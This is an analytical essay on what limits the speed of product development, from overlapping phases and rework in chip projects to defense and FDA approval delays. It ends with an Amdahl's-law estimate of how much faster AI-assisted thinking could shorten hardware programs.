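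Cankurtaran, Langerak and Hultink's *Managerial Decision Making in Project Acceleration* summarizes the study's other results. Projects with frequent milestones tended to be shorter, whether uncertainty fell quickly or slowly. More testing helped only when uncertainty fell slowly, probably because those teams still had more to learn. Projects with more design iterations tended to take longer in both groups.

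Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found the opposite result for iterations in the computer projects they studied, perhaps because more of the iterations in the electronics projects repeated finished work. The two studies' results for overlap are closer, since Eisenhardt and Tabrizi linked it to faster development only in the more predictable parts of the computer industry.

Neither study assigned overlap to projects at random. Teams that settle their specifications early may also have simpler products or more experience, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of overlap.

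### Two chip projects that stalled

A project whose phases overlap a lot can seem to be going well until shortly before its deadline. The later version of Ford and Sterman's *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003) describes two chip projects where this happened: Python, which they used to build their simulation model, and another they call Rattlesnake.

| | Rattlesnake | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 34 weeks | 39 weeks |
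| Actual length | 81 weeks | 69 weeks |
| Complete at the planned finish | 79 percent | 73 percent |
| Average progress per week until then | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Average progress per week afterwards | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

Managers call this pattern the "90 percent syndrome". A project stays on schedule until it is about 90 percent complete, then slows down and takes about twice as long as planned. A manager at another company told the researchers that its average product took 225 percent of the projected time, with a standard deviation of 85 percentage points.

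Overlap caused only part of the overruns. Rattlesnake's plan assumed no iteration, and Python's developers described their plans as unrealistically optimistic, so part of each overrun came from measuring a normal project against a bad plan. The company never developed the same chips one phase at a time, so nobody knows whether that would have taken longer.

### Why progress slows near the end

Part of the explanation is the rework cycle, in which faulty work counts as finished until someone finds the error. Overlapping phases also affect how far an error spreads and how long it takes to correct.

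Most phases involve useful work early in a project, but near the end much of the remaining work may depend on a single correction. If a test finds a short circuit in a prototype chip, the test engineers and designers first have to locate it. After the designers correct it, others have to redo the layout, prepare new masks (the stencils used to print the circuit), make another prototype, and test it. Rattlesnake needed two such rounds. If they account for all 47 extra weeks, each took more than five months on average.

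An error caught in a design review may take only a day to correct. When phases overlap, the teams on later phases are more likely to have done much of their work before anyone can find the error, and they then have to correct their own work too.

Checking also suffers when phases overlap. Engineers at a large manufacturer told Ford and Sterman that they had no time, so they put off or cut short their analyses of how a part could fail. They also reused parts from an early prototype in a later one, so tests of the later prototype covered only some of the new design.

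Engineers may even stay silent about errors they know of. According to Ford and Sterman, some hope that another group will have to admit a problem first. If that delays the schedule, they can use the extra time to correct their own error before anyone hears about it.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Ford and Sterman wrote, construction firms had been overlapping phases for decades, and their projects still showed the syndrome.

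### How much more overlap would help?

Ford and Sterman used their model of Python to see what would happen if its phases overlapped more. With "50 percent more" overlap, a phase that could previously have done half its work by a given point can now do three-quarters.

| | Base case | 50 percent more overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, as a share of the base case | 100 percent | 78 percent |
| Total work including rework, as a share of the project's scope | 155 percent | 127 percent |
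| Errors left at release, as a share of the project's scope | 5 percent | 6.7 percent |

Adding the same amount of overlap again cut the duration by only "another 6%". That leaves 72 percent of the original duration if the 6 percent is measured from the original, or about 73 percent if it is measured from the already shortened duration. Further overlap saved almost nothing.

The total work fell, even though more overlap should mean more rework. Ford and Sterman say that overlap does add rework, but that a larger effect outweighs it. Errors travel further before anyone finds them, so each trip around the correction loop takes longer, and the project probably goes through fewer loops before it ends. The extra uncorrected errors can't directly explain much of the reduction, because they amount to only 1.7 percent of the scope, while the work fell by 28 percent of the scope.

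Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay and the cost of an error that reaches customers. If the base case lasts 69 weeks, as Python did, the extra overlap saves about 15 weeks. In a project with 1,000 tasks, it also leaves 17 more errors in the product. If each week of delay costs $100,000, the time saved is worth about $1.5 million, so the overlap saves money if the extra errors cost less than about $88,000 each. A confusing menu on a consumer device probably costs less than that, but a fault that forces a carmaker to recall vehicles could cost far more than the time saved is worth.

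Errors increase in the simulation partly because Ford and Sterman assumed, based on their interviews, that people become less likely to notice errors as phases overlap more. The simulation therefore doesn't provide independent evidence that this happens. A firm that protected its design reviews might see a smaller increase in errors.

The model also assumes the project always has enough people. In a real firm, two overlapping phases may need the same engineers. If those engineers are already busy 90 percent of the time, the extra work could lengthen their queues and cancel much of the time saved by overlapping.

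### What studies across industries find

Cankurtaran and colleagues also list selected studies of practices firms use to speed up development. The table shows how many of those studies linked each practice to faster development, slower development or neither.

| Practice | Studies | Faster | No clear effect | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping phases | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross-functional teams | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
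| Involving suppliers | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Computer-aided design | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards for keeping to the schedule | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| More design iterations | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| More testing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Overlap has the best record in the table, slightly ahead of cross-functional teams. But this kind of count gives large and tiny effects equal weight, and "no clear effect" may mean only that a study had too few projects to detect one. The list also doesn't include every study, and journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

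The studies differ on whether uncertainty reduces the benefit of overlapping phases. One found that overlap helped less when the technology was uncertain, which is consistent with Terwiesch and Loch. Another found that the benefit didn't depend on how new the product or process technology was. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a project can use new technology and still settle its main dimensions early.

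A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, is a better guide than a count. *Understanding Antecedents of New Product Development Speed* (Chen, Damanpour and Reilly, 2010) examined 17 factors that might affect development speed. Process and team factors had more consistent effects across situations than strategy and project factors, so a practice such as overlap is more likely to work in more than one industry. But the results also depended on how researchers measured speed and where they got their data, so part of the variation between studies comes from the research methods.

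*Consequences of new product development speed* (Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin, 2013) counts five earlier meta-analyses that involve development speed, two of which looked at what produces it. The paper's conference version repeated that analysis and got broadly similar results. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although meta-analyses on the same topic usually share many of their studies.

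Gerwin and Barrowman (2002), in *An Evaluation of Research on Integrated Product Development*, combined studies of a broader approach that includes overlap, cross-functional teams and shared tools. They found that some, but not all, of these features were related to project performance. They also criticized how researchers had defined the features and measured performance. When a firm adopts several of these practices at once, it is hard to tell how much of the time saved comes from overlap. Mallick and Schroeder called the evidence on concurrent development inconclusive.

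Overlapping phases can save time and also push errors later in the same project. The evidence for the time saved is better because it comes from many real projects, while the 34 percent rise in errors comes from one simulation. But measuring a project only up to launch leaves out the work of fixing errors that customers find. At General Motors' truck group, nearly 30 percent of the rework came in the year after launch. Overlap probably shortens most programs, but by less than their launch dates suggest, because those dates exclude later repairs.

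Managers may also use overlap where it helps least. Cankurtaran and colleagues gave 88 practitioners a description of a hypothetical project and asked how they would speed it up. For very innovative products, the participants preferred frequent iteration, testing and milestones. When the target was an ambitious cut in development time, they also chose a group of methods that includes overlap. If managers do the same on real projects, they will tend to add overlap to those whose information is likely to be finalized late.

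### What faster communication or analysis would change

In the fan example, the toolmaker lost the most time when a change was likely and slow to correct. Suppose the designers decide to change the shape at the end of week 7 but don't tell the toolmaker until they release the finished design three weeks later. The correction takes twice as long as the work the toolmaker has done so far. The chance of a change is 80 percent unless the table gives another figure.

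| What the company does | Average weeks until the mold is ready |
|---|---|
| The toolmaker waits for the finished design | 22 |
| The toolmaker starts after week 5 and hears of a change after week 10 | 25 |
| The toolmaker hears of it after week 7 instead | 20.2 |
| Early simulation cuts the chance of a change to 40 percent | 21 |
| Early simulation and earlier notice | 18.6 |
| The design takes 5 weeks instead of 10, and the toolmaker waits for it | 17 |

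Earlier notice saves almost five weeks on average, even though design and cutting are no faster. Either earlier notice or early simulation alone is enough to make the early start worthwhile. Halving the design time works even better, because the toolmaker can start from the finished shape after week 5 and has nothing to correct.

Faster design saves less time in a program that already overlaps its phases successfully. With a 20 percent chance of a one-week correction, the mold is ready after 17.2 weeks on average. If the design took half as long and the toolmaker still started halfway through it, the mold would be ready about two and a half weeks sooner. The saving would be five weeks if the toolmaker waited for the finished design, because all of the design time would then delay the mold, instead of only the first half.

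Late information can also keep a problem from going away. If two teams each adjust their part to fit the other's design from last month, the parts may still not fit. In *Information hiding in product development*, Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues found that such delays make problems recur, so a project swings between being on schedule and falling behind. Sharing changes immediately should reduce this.

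More communication also takes time. *Simulation of the New Product Development Process for Performance Improvement* describes a computer model of overlap and contact between departments. In the model, increasing contact eventually led to a trade-off between development time and effort. Faster reading and writing would reduce the effort, but would help less if the messages contained the wrong kind of information. An executive at the German carmaker complained to Terwiesch and colleagues that people in later phases expected the same finished plans as before, only six months earlier.

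Faster thinking also reduces the time that late changes take when the later task is thinking work. A programmer who can rewrite control software in an hour has little reason to wait for the final specification. A toolmaker who has already cut the steel gains much less, because redrawing the mold is only a small part of correcting it. Firms would therefore be able to overlap design tasks with each other more freely than design and toolmaking.

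Tahera and colleagues recommend that the diesel company run simulated tests alongside the physical ones, so that engineers learn more before they begin the next design. If a simulation predicts early on that a cylinder head will crack, the designers can change it before the company orders more parts. But the company still can't approve the new cylinder head until it passes the physical test.

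## Measuring the time taken by approvals

After a design passes a test, someone has to write up the result and someone with authority has to accept it before the design can be released. In the climate-control model, each change waited an average of 20 hours for a weekly approval meeting. Approving a whole program can take much longer.

Suppose a company is developing a stairlift, and its safety board has to approve the design before anyone orders production tools.

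| What happens | Weeks | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the safety file | 6 | Preparing documents |
| The file waits for the board, which reads it and asks for changes | 6 | Waiting for a decision |
| Engineers repeat a load test and rewrite two chapters | 4 | Redoing work |
| The new version waits for the board, which approves it | 4 | Waiting for a decision |

If the company records only the dates of submission and approval, it will measure 14 weeks and may blame the board for all of them, although its own engineers spent four of those weeks redoing work. It will also miss the six weeks they spent writing the file before submitting it.

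The approval takes 20 weeks in total, but it may delay the product by less. If other engineers run a 16-week endurance test at the same time, and both must finish before the company orders tools, the approval delays the tools by only four weeks. If the endurance test took 22 weeks, the approval would cause no delay. But if the company required approval before the test could start, the approval would delay the tools by the full 20 weeks. Writing the file twice as fast would save three weeks in the first and last cases and nothing in the second.

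### Two years of paperwork

GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) surveyed the managers of 24 major US weapons programs. Each program had recently passed Milestone B or Milestone C, the decision to start production. To reach its milestone, a program had to meet up to 49 information requirements, including an acquisition strategy, a test plan and a plan for preventing corrosion. Meeting them all took over two years on average. Program staff spent an average of 5,600 working days on the documents, roughly two years of work for a dozen people.

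A single requirement took about a year. If 49 one-year tasks fit into about two years, roughly half of them must have been open at any time, so finishing one document sooner wouldn't necessarily bring the milestone forward. The slowest document took almost two years and probably set the milestone date.

About half of each year went to writing and half to review. The 5,600 days average about 114 per requirement, enough to keep one person busy for nearly all six months of writing. This suggests the writing half involved a lot of work, although several people may have written in short bursts and waited in between.

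The survey has no matching figure for the review half, because program offices don't know how much time the officials above them spend on a document. It therefore doesn't separate the time a document was being read from the time it sat in a queue. The review half probably also includes most of the work that program staff redid at a reviewer's request.

Documents went through reviews at up to eight levels of the organization, generally one level at a time. As many as 56 offices could review an Air Force acquisition strategy, some of them more than once. If each level had a 90 percent chance of passing a document unchanged, the document would have an 81 percent chance of getting through two levels unchanged, but only a 43 percent chance of getting through eight.

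Some of the changes went beyond what the final decision maker wanted. One Navy program's systems engineering plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as staff asked for more information, even though the senior official responsible for such plans had asked only for limited, specific information.

Acquisition officials rated 24 of the 49 requirements as high value, 20 as moderate and five as lower. Program managers thought the reviews added high value to only 10 percent of the documents. The managers were judging their own overseers, so some bias is likely, but officials higher up in the military services gave similar ratings.

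GAO measured how long the paperwork took, not how long engineers were idle because of it. The two years are therefore an upper limit on the delay the paperwork caused. GAO also warns that the programs surveyed don't represent all major programs.

### Companies that decide in weeks

GAO also visited Boeing, Caterpillar, Cummins, Honda and Motorola Solutions. The companies said a milestone decision typically took a few months, or sometimes a few weeks, with one or two levels of review. They prepared similar documents, but managers within the program approved most of them, and senior managers saw a summary. At Motorola Solutions, the decision makers received the summary about a week before the meeting and raised their concerns individually beforehand, so the meeting usually lasted about 30 minutes.

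The comparison probably makes the companies look faster than they were. Several held regular meetings between program staff and senior managers throughout development, so much of the reviewing happened before the final few weeks. GAO had chosen the companies because they were known for developing products well, and their products were often simpler than weapons. Their managers also had a stake in their company's profits, which gave them a reason to report problems early.

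A few classified weapons programs are a closer comparison. They had fewer levels of review and generally needed two months for a milestone decision, according to service officials. But many of the laws that apply to other major programs don't apply to them.

### Central oversight and faster programs

*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used data on more than 200 programs to compare periods of strong central oversight with periods when the Office of the Secretary of Defense left more decisions to the military services. Programs that started under strong central oversight reached initial capability 15.6 months sooner on average. If approvals were a major cause of delay, these programs should have been slower. They also overran their planned schedules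 by 15.6 percentage points less, although the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.07).

GAO's findings and Dwyer's can both be right. Dwyer measures time from Milestone B or C, which leaves out paperwork done before Milestone B. That can explain only part of the difference, because 13 of GAO's 24 programs were preparing for Milestone C, and Dwyer counts that period for programs that started at Milestone B.

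Much of the paperwork may also have run alongside engineering work that took longer. Decentralized programs could still face review, since the services have several layers of reviewers of their own.

A review can also take months and prevent more delay than it adds. Suppose it adds six months to every program but cuts the chance of a three-year delay from 40 percent to 20 percent. It then prevents an average of 7.2 months of delay, so programs finish 1.2 months sooner on average. Dwyer similarly suggests that central officials restrain the services' habit of promoting programs with optimistic schedules. But a more realistic schedule would reduce the overrun even if the program took just as long, so the smaller overruns aren't evidence of faster work.

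### What seven reform periods can show

Dwyer compared periods of reform, seven of which had usable results. Oversight was centralized in four and decentralized in three. Programs from the same period were affected by the same wars, budgets and technology, so 200 programs aren't 200 independent tests. If oversight had no effect on speed, the four centralized periods would still have a 1 in 35 chance of being the four fastest. In fact, programs from the first three periods were faster than those from the next three, and both groups included both kinds of oversight.

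The result also depends on how researchers label the periods. A few months earlier, Dwyer and colleagues had classed Robert McNamara's 1960s reforms as decentralized and the review council David Packard created soon afterwards as centralized. The later study reversed both labels. In the earlier study, programs under centralized oversight were still faster on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

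The link has other possible explanations. Reformers sometimes tighten control after a run of bad programs, and the next programs might have done better anyway. Dwyer also left out cancelled programs, so if strict officials cancel more of the troubled ones, those that remain will look faster.

I would therefore trust the finding that central oversight didn't slow programs much more than the finding that it made them faster.

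### Weapons programs in 2026

GAO reports that since the 2015 survey, Congress has moved milestone decisions for major programs to the services, and the services have adopted an electronic system meant to get documents reviewed within 14 days. If eight levels each took the full 14 days in turn, a review would still take 16 weeks.

Programs haven't become faster overall. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports an expected average time from program start to initial capability of just over 12 years, compared with almost 12 years in the previous assessment (Carson, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, 2026). This doesn't show that the new approval process failed, because many of the programs started before it did and the mix of programs changes every year.

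The 12-year figure also needs some care because it seems to describe mainly programs that had not yet reached initial capability. The 43 programs that had reached it took an average of 132 months, and 17 that had not were expected to take an average of 149. Together they average about 137 months, or 11.4 years. The 12-year figure leaves out six programs that have no new date yet.

A snapshot of unfinished programs also overrepresents slow ones. If the department starts one five-year program and one 15-year program every year, the average program takes ten years. But at any time five short programs and 15 long ones are under way, and those average 12.5 years. This may explain part of the gap between GAO's figure and Dwyer's average of 6.9 years. Dwyer also counted upgrades that started at Milestone C, which tend to be quick.

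The department has a separate rapid pathway that lets programs meant to finish within five years avoid much of the traditional process. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology, which generally means technology not yet demonstrated in realistic conditions. Lighter approval couldn't make that technology ready. The Army didn't identify the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the program joined the pathway, and several turned out to be immature.

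The F-15EX fighter program started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, but the work was easier because the aircraft was a new version of an existing one.

In the 2015 survey, reviewing a program's technology readiness assessment took an average of seven months. Even if all seven months were on the critical path, the review would save as much time as it took by preventing a three-year delay in about one program in five.

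### Medical devices and the 90-day reply

A company can't sell a high-risk medical device, such as an artificial heart valve, in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA aims to decide within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an expert panel. It met the 180-day goal in 201 of 205 decisions on applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025, according to its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

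Companies wait much longer than 180 days. MedTech Dive (2026) reports an analyst's estimate that approvals took 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 the year before. A few very slow cases raised the 2026 average, which covers only 23 approvals.

The main reason for the gap is probably that the FDA's goal counts only "FDA days". *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products* explains that a request for more information can stop the clock until the company answers, which can add weeks or months. If the FDA used 180 of the 402 days, the company took the other 222, or 55 percent, to answer. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of applications.

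The FDA aims to send its first substantive reply within 90 days, and in each year from 2023 to 2026 the average was between 87 and 89 days. At least 80 percent of replies took 86 days or more. Devices differ too much for the work alone to explain such similar times, so reviewers probably plan around the goal. Faster reading might therefore not lead to earlier replies unless the goal changed.

Companies more often use a different route, called 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale. Clearance averaged about 156 days in early 2026. Another MedTech Dive (2026) article reports that a draft agreement would lower the goal from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032.

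The share of a program spent in review depends on how long the company worked on the device before applying. The development times in the table are examples, not measurements.

| Years of development before applying | Share if review takes 180 days | Share if it takes 402 days | Share if it takes 599 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| 8 | 6% | 12% | 17% |

Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* that FDA submission and review make up only 0.5 percent of the cost of developing a complex device. Like the molds in Kodak's plan, a review can account for a much larger share of development time than of cost.

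If a third of the 222 days goes to writing answers and the rest to new tests, writing twice as fast would save 37 days. That is less than 2 percent of the total time for a program that spent five years in development before applying. Better first applications could save more if they led the FDA to ask for fewer new tests.

### Waiting for money or evidence

Some approvals depend on a budget. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticizes a planning process in which the Department of Defense has to secure long-range funding before it fully understands a program. Leading companies, by contrast, reassess a product's business case at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design.

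Suppose money for new programs becomes available only on October 1 each year. A program approved on November 1 then waits 11 months. If faster drafting had moved its approval up to September 1, it could have started a year earlier. But a program approved on August 1 would start no sooner if it were approved in June. If approvals fall evenly through the year, cutting two months of paperwork lets one program in six start a year earlier and doesn't change the start dates of the other five. A program that already has money in its budget doesn't face this wait.

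A rising defense budget doesn't seem to speed programs up. Dwyer found that programs started while the budget was rising took 9.6 months longer on average than those started while it was falling, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The comparison doesn't measure how long programs waited for a yearly funding decision.

The law can also require evidence that takes time to produce. Before Milestone B, the official in charge has to certify that a program's technology has worked in a relevant environment. Someone could write the certificate in an afternoon, but demonstrating the technology might take a year.

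### What faster writing and reading would save

Take a defense document that needs 26 weeks to write and 26 weeks to pass eight levels of review. Suppose that every level takes equally long, that someone at each level spends two days reading the document, and that the rest of the time goes to waiting and corrections.

| Change | Weeks saved |
|---|---|
| Staff write the document twice as fast | 13 |
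| Reviewers read twice as fast | 1.6 |
| The document goes through two levels instead of eight | 19.5 |

Faster reading would save more if it also shortened a queue, and less if reviewers wait for a meeting or work to a deadline.

If documents become easier to write, they may also get longer. If every plan grew from 100 pages to 243, as the Navy's did, a reviewer who read twice as fast would still need about 22 percent more time.

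## Estimating how much faster thinking would shorten a program

The time a program saves from faster thinking depends on how much of its critical path is thinking work and how the rest of the path changes when that work speeds up.

The usual starting point is Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. A computer with many processors can split up part of a job, but the rest has to run one step at a time, which limits the speedup from adding processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies the law to AI agents and the people who direct them.

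### The formula and its ceiling

Suppose a program takes T months and thinking work is a share f of its critical path. Thinking then takes fT months and everything else takes (1 − f)T. If thinking becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes:

new length = (1 − f)T + fT/s

Dividing the old length by the new one gives the speedup:

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s approaches zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

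| Thinking's share of the critical path | Thinking twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25 percent | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Doubling the speed of thinking saves half the months that infinitely fast thinking would save, and a tenfold increase saves 90 percent of them. Beyond that point, an error in s, the speedup, hardly matters, but an error in f, the share of the program spent thinking, still does. If thinking becomes ten times faster, a planner who puts f at 50 percent when it is really 25 percent will expect a program to take 55 percent of its original length, but it will take 77.5 percent.

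Few studies measure f directly. At Rolls-Royce, engineers' manual work took up 37 percent of the lead time for planning how to make a component. If all of that was thinking work, faster thinking could have made the planning at most about 1.6 times as fast.

### A 40-month program, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A company needs 40 months to develop an electric outboard motor, and all the months in the table are on the critical path. "Internal waiting" is time when work waits for someone inside the company. Building and testing happen in three rounds of six months each. "Approval" covers only waiting for decisions from outside, so time spent writing the approval documents counts as thinking.

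| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Thinking | Internal waiting | Building | Testing | Approval | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 31 |
| Internal waiting shrinks equally | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 23.8 |
| Two build-test rounds instead of three | 1 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4 | 17.8 |
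| One round | 1 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 11.8 |

The first result, 31 months, comes from Amdahl's law with f = 0.25 and s = 10. The program becomes 1.29 times as fast and takes 22.5 percent less time. This assumes that every kind of thinking speeds up by the same factor, including decisions that managers keep for themselves. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues that the new parts of a task still need human thought, one step after another, however many agents do the routine parts. If two of the ten months of thinking went to decisions that people still made at their old speed, the program would take 32.8 months.

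The drop to 23.8 months requires all the internal waiting to be for people whose own work has sped up. Queues for busy people can shrink even more than the work does, but waits for weekly meetings or shared machines don't shrink. If half of the eight months were spent waiting for such meetings or machines, the total would be 27.4 months. The drop also requires that the company not fill the freed time with more projects.

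Going from three rounds to two takes better thinking, because a faster designer who makes the same mistakes still needs three prototypes. Suppose every round has the same chance p of producing a motor that passes. The average number of rounds is then 1/p, and the average length of the program in months is:

5.8 + 6/p

The 5.8 months are thinking, waiting and approval. An average of three rounds corresponds to p = 1/3, and an average of two to p = 1/2. An average of exactly one round would require p = 1, which no engineer could promise. But the company can get most of the benefit with a lower p. The average time is 13.8 months at p = 0.75 and about 12.5 months at p = 0.9.

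The number of rounds affects the estimate most. If it stayed at three and the other assumptions held, the program would take 23.8 months instead of 11.8. Removing only the faster thinking would bring the total to 20.8 months, and removing only the shorter waits would bring it to 19.

Fewer rounds could even help a company whose people think no faster than before. If the original thinking and waiting were spread evenly over the three rounds, a program with only one would take 16 months:

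(10 + 8 + 10 + 8)/3 + 4 = 16

That is about half the 31 months the program would take if the company thought ten times as fast and changed nothing else. Assuming that design work is spread evenly across the rounds is probably too optimistic, since the first round usually needs the most, but even a fairly large correction would not close the gap.

### How the formula can mislead

f is a share of calendar time, and the easiest mistake is to measure it in hours of effort. In Kodak's plan for its film cartridge, the specification, concept, designs and testing program take 226 of 354 person-weeks, or 64 percent. If thinking took the same share of effort on the outboard motor, an analyst who used 64 percent as f would estimate that making thinking ten times as fast would shorten the program to 17 months. The correct estimate, based on calendar time, is 31 months.

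Saving engineering hours does not necessarily shorten a program. *Faster and Faster* (Peters and Eppinger, 2024), a field study of the robots that the British company Ocado builds for its grocery warehouses, reports that automatic checks of design files saved the company more than 2,500 engineering hours. That is well over a year of one person's work, but engineers merged nearly 6,000 design changes during the project, so the average saving was probably less than half an hour per change. We can't tell from the total whether any of those savings meant the robot was finished sooner.

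In the same study, Ocado's contract manufacturers used to take three weeks or more of calendar time to verify the data they received, and after the automation they could do it in as little as three days. If production was waiting for that check, the robot could have been ready two and a half weeks sooner. Peters and Eppinger don't give a lead time for the whole robot. These automations were scripts, so they are weak evidence of what AI agents can do.

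The critical path can also move. Suppose a supplier needs 28 months from the first day to develop a custom battery for the outboard motor, and the company needs the battery only at the end. The battery wouldn't affect the 40-month program or the 31-month one. But the 23.8-, 17.8- and 11.8-month programs would all take 28 months, and the company would gain nothing from reducing the number of rounds. A planner has to recalculate the path after each improvement and include chains that used to have a year of float.

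The formula also keeps the other tasks at their original length, so it leaves out the time saved by avoiding a mistake. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus, for each thing that could go wrong, its probability multiplied by the delay it would cause. By that reasoning, slower and more careful thinking, like a long review, can shorten a program if it prevents more delay than it adds.

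Chip companies have many mistakes to avoid. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects reported that their first silicon worked, and 75 percent were behind schedule. A software vendor sponsored the survey and the companies assessed themselves, so the percentages are rough.

Engineers may also redesign the product so that it needs less testing. They could choose a bearing with a long service record instead of a slightly lighter new one, or divide the motor into modules so that a change to one doesn't require new tests of the others. Wang illustrates the second idea with an invented chip change that takes 100 units of time, of which 20 go to designing it, 10 to coordination and 70 to checking. Designing 20 times as fast reduces the total to 81. If engineers then have to repeat only a quarter of the checks, and keeping track of which ones are still valid takes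 four units, the total falls to 32.5:

20/20 + 10 + 4 + 70/4 = 32.5

Wang notes that modular boundaries and extra buffering can make a chip larger or slower, or increase its power use. The reuse is also safe only if engineers know everything that a change affects. A small edit to a control signal can alter the timing across a whole chip, and engineers then have to rerun nearly all the physical checks.

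The last problem is that a firm may not want to finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, that people with more computing power often solve a bigger problem in the same time. The outboard company could still spend ten months thinking but do ten times as much of it, perhaps comparing hundreds of hull and propeller combinations, and have a better motor after the same 40 months. A study that measured only lead time would miss this benefit of faster thinking.

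If the more ambitious motor also needed a fourth build-test round, the program would take longer than before. In the fastest version of the example, the extra ambition could quickly cancel the time saved, because each round adds six months and all the thinking takes only one month.

### The case for a physical and institutional limit

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help if it has run out of planes. Similarly, once intelligence is plentiful, a shortage of something else limits progress.

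Amodei lists five things that could limit progress at that point:

- the speed of the outside world
- a lack of data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- human constraints such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Most of these appear in the outboard example. Cutting a mold and running a durability test depend on the speed of the outside world. A company that has no record of how a new seal wears out lacks data, and more reasoning won't supply it. The four months of approval are a human constraint.

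The argument is strongest for experiments that depend on each other. Amodei writes that experiments and hardware design have a certain "latency" and need an "irreducible" number of iterations, because some things can't be worked out by logic. In the example, the latency is six months, the length of one build-test round. If the program needs at least two rounds, it will take at least 16 months, including four months for approval, even if thinking and internal waiting take no time. If one round is enough, the minimum is ten months.

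Amodei predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. He rejects the view that data and social factors would leave little for better intelligence to add. But the tenfold figure is for a whole field, where thousands of projects can run at once, and running projects in parallel raises the rate of discovery without shortening any one of them. Using the figure as s in the formula would be a mistake, and using it as the speedup of a single hardware program would be a worse one.

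Economists make a related argument about "weak links", tasks that everything else depends on. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, all tasks are necessary, and a large amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. They ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

new output/old output = (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

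Here c is the share of costs that goes to the tasks that become infinitely productive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − c), the same form as Amdahl's ceiling. Tasks then limit output in the model the way consecutive tasks limit a program.

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of the economy. If σ is 1/2, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent. If σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by less than 20 percent.

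A hardware planner can't put these percentages into a schedule, because c is a share of cost and f is a share of time. The figures do show that the reasoning behind Amdahl's law applies well beyond a single program, provided that tasks are hard to substitute for each other. If σ were 3/4, the same change would more than triple output. The result for cognitive work therefore depends heavily on σ, which is difficult to measure.

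Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Similarly, faster thinking and shorter internal waits remove 16.2 of the outboard program's 40 months, but the remaining steps still take almost two years.

### The case that better thinking removes the limit

The opposing view is that these bottlenecks may not be irreducible. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that most of them can't be sped up or avoided. A planner who treats three rounds of prototypes as a fixed requirement is assuming that nobody will find a better simulation, a more informative test or a design that is easier to get right.

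The car industry's history gives this objection some support. Japanese toolmakers in the 1980s needed a year or more for a car's body dies, and a planner at the time could reasonably have treated that as a physical minimum. Nissan later reported developing a whole car in less time.

Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful. A prototype with sensors in 50 places may reveal the cause of a failure that would otherwise take two more prototypes to find. Amodei agrees that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can focus on the main questions. He also says that intelligence will increasingly find ways around the other limits. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many rounds will remain and how quickly that number will fall.

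A more ambitious version of the argument is that AI will build faster facilities. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work cheaply, since the machinery it would need is fairly straightforward to build. The article uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year, instead of every few decades.

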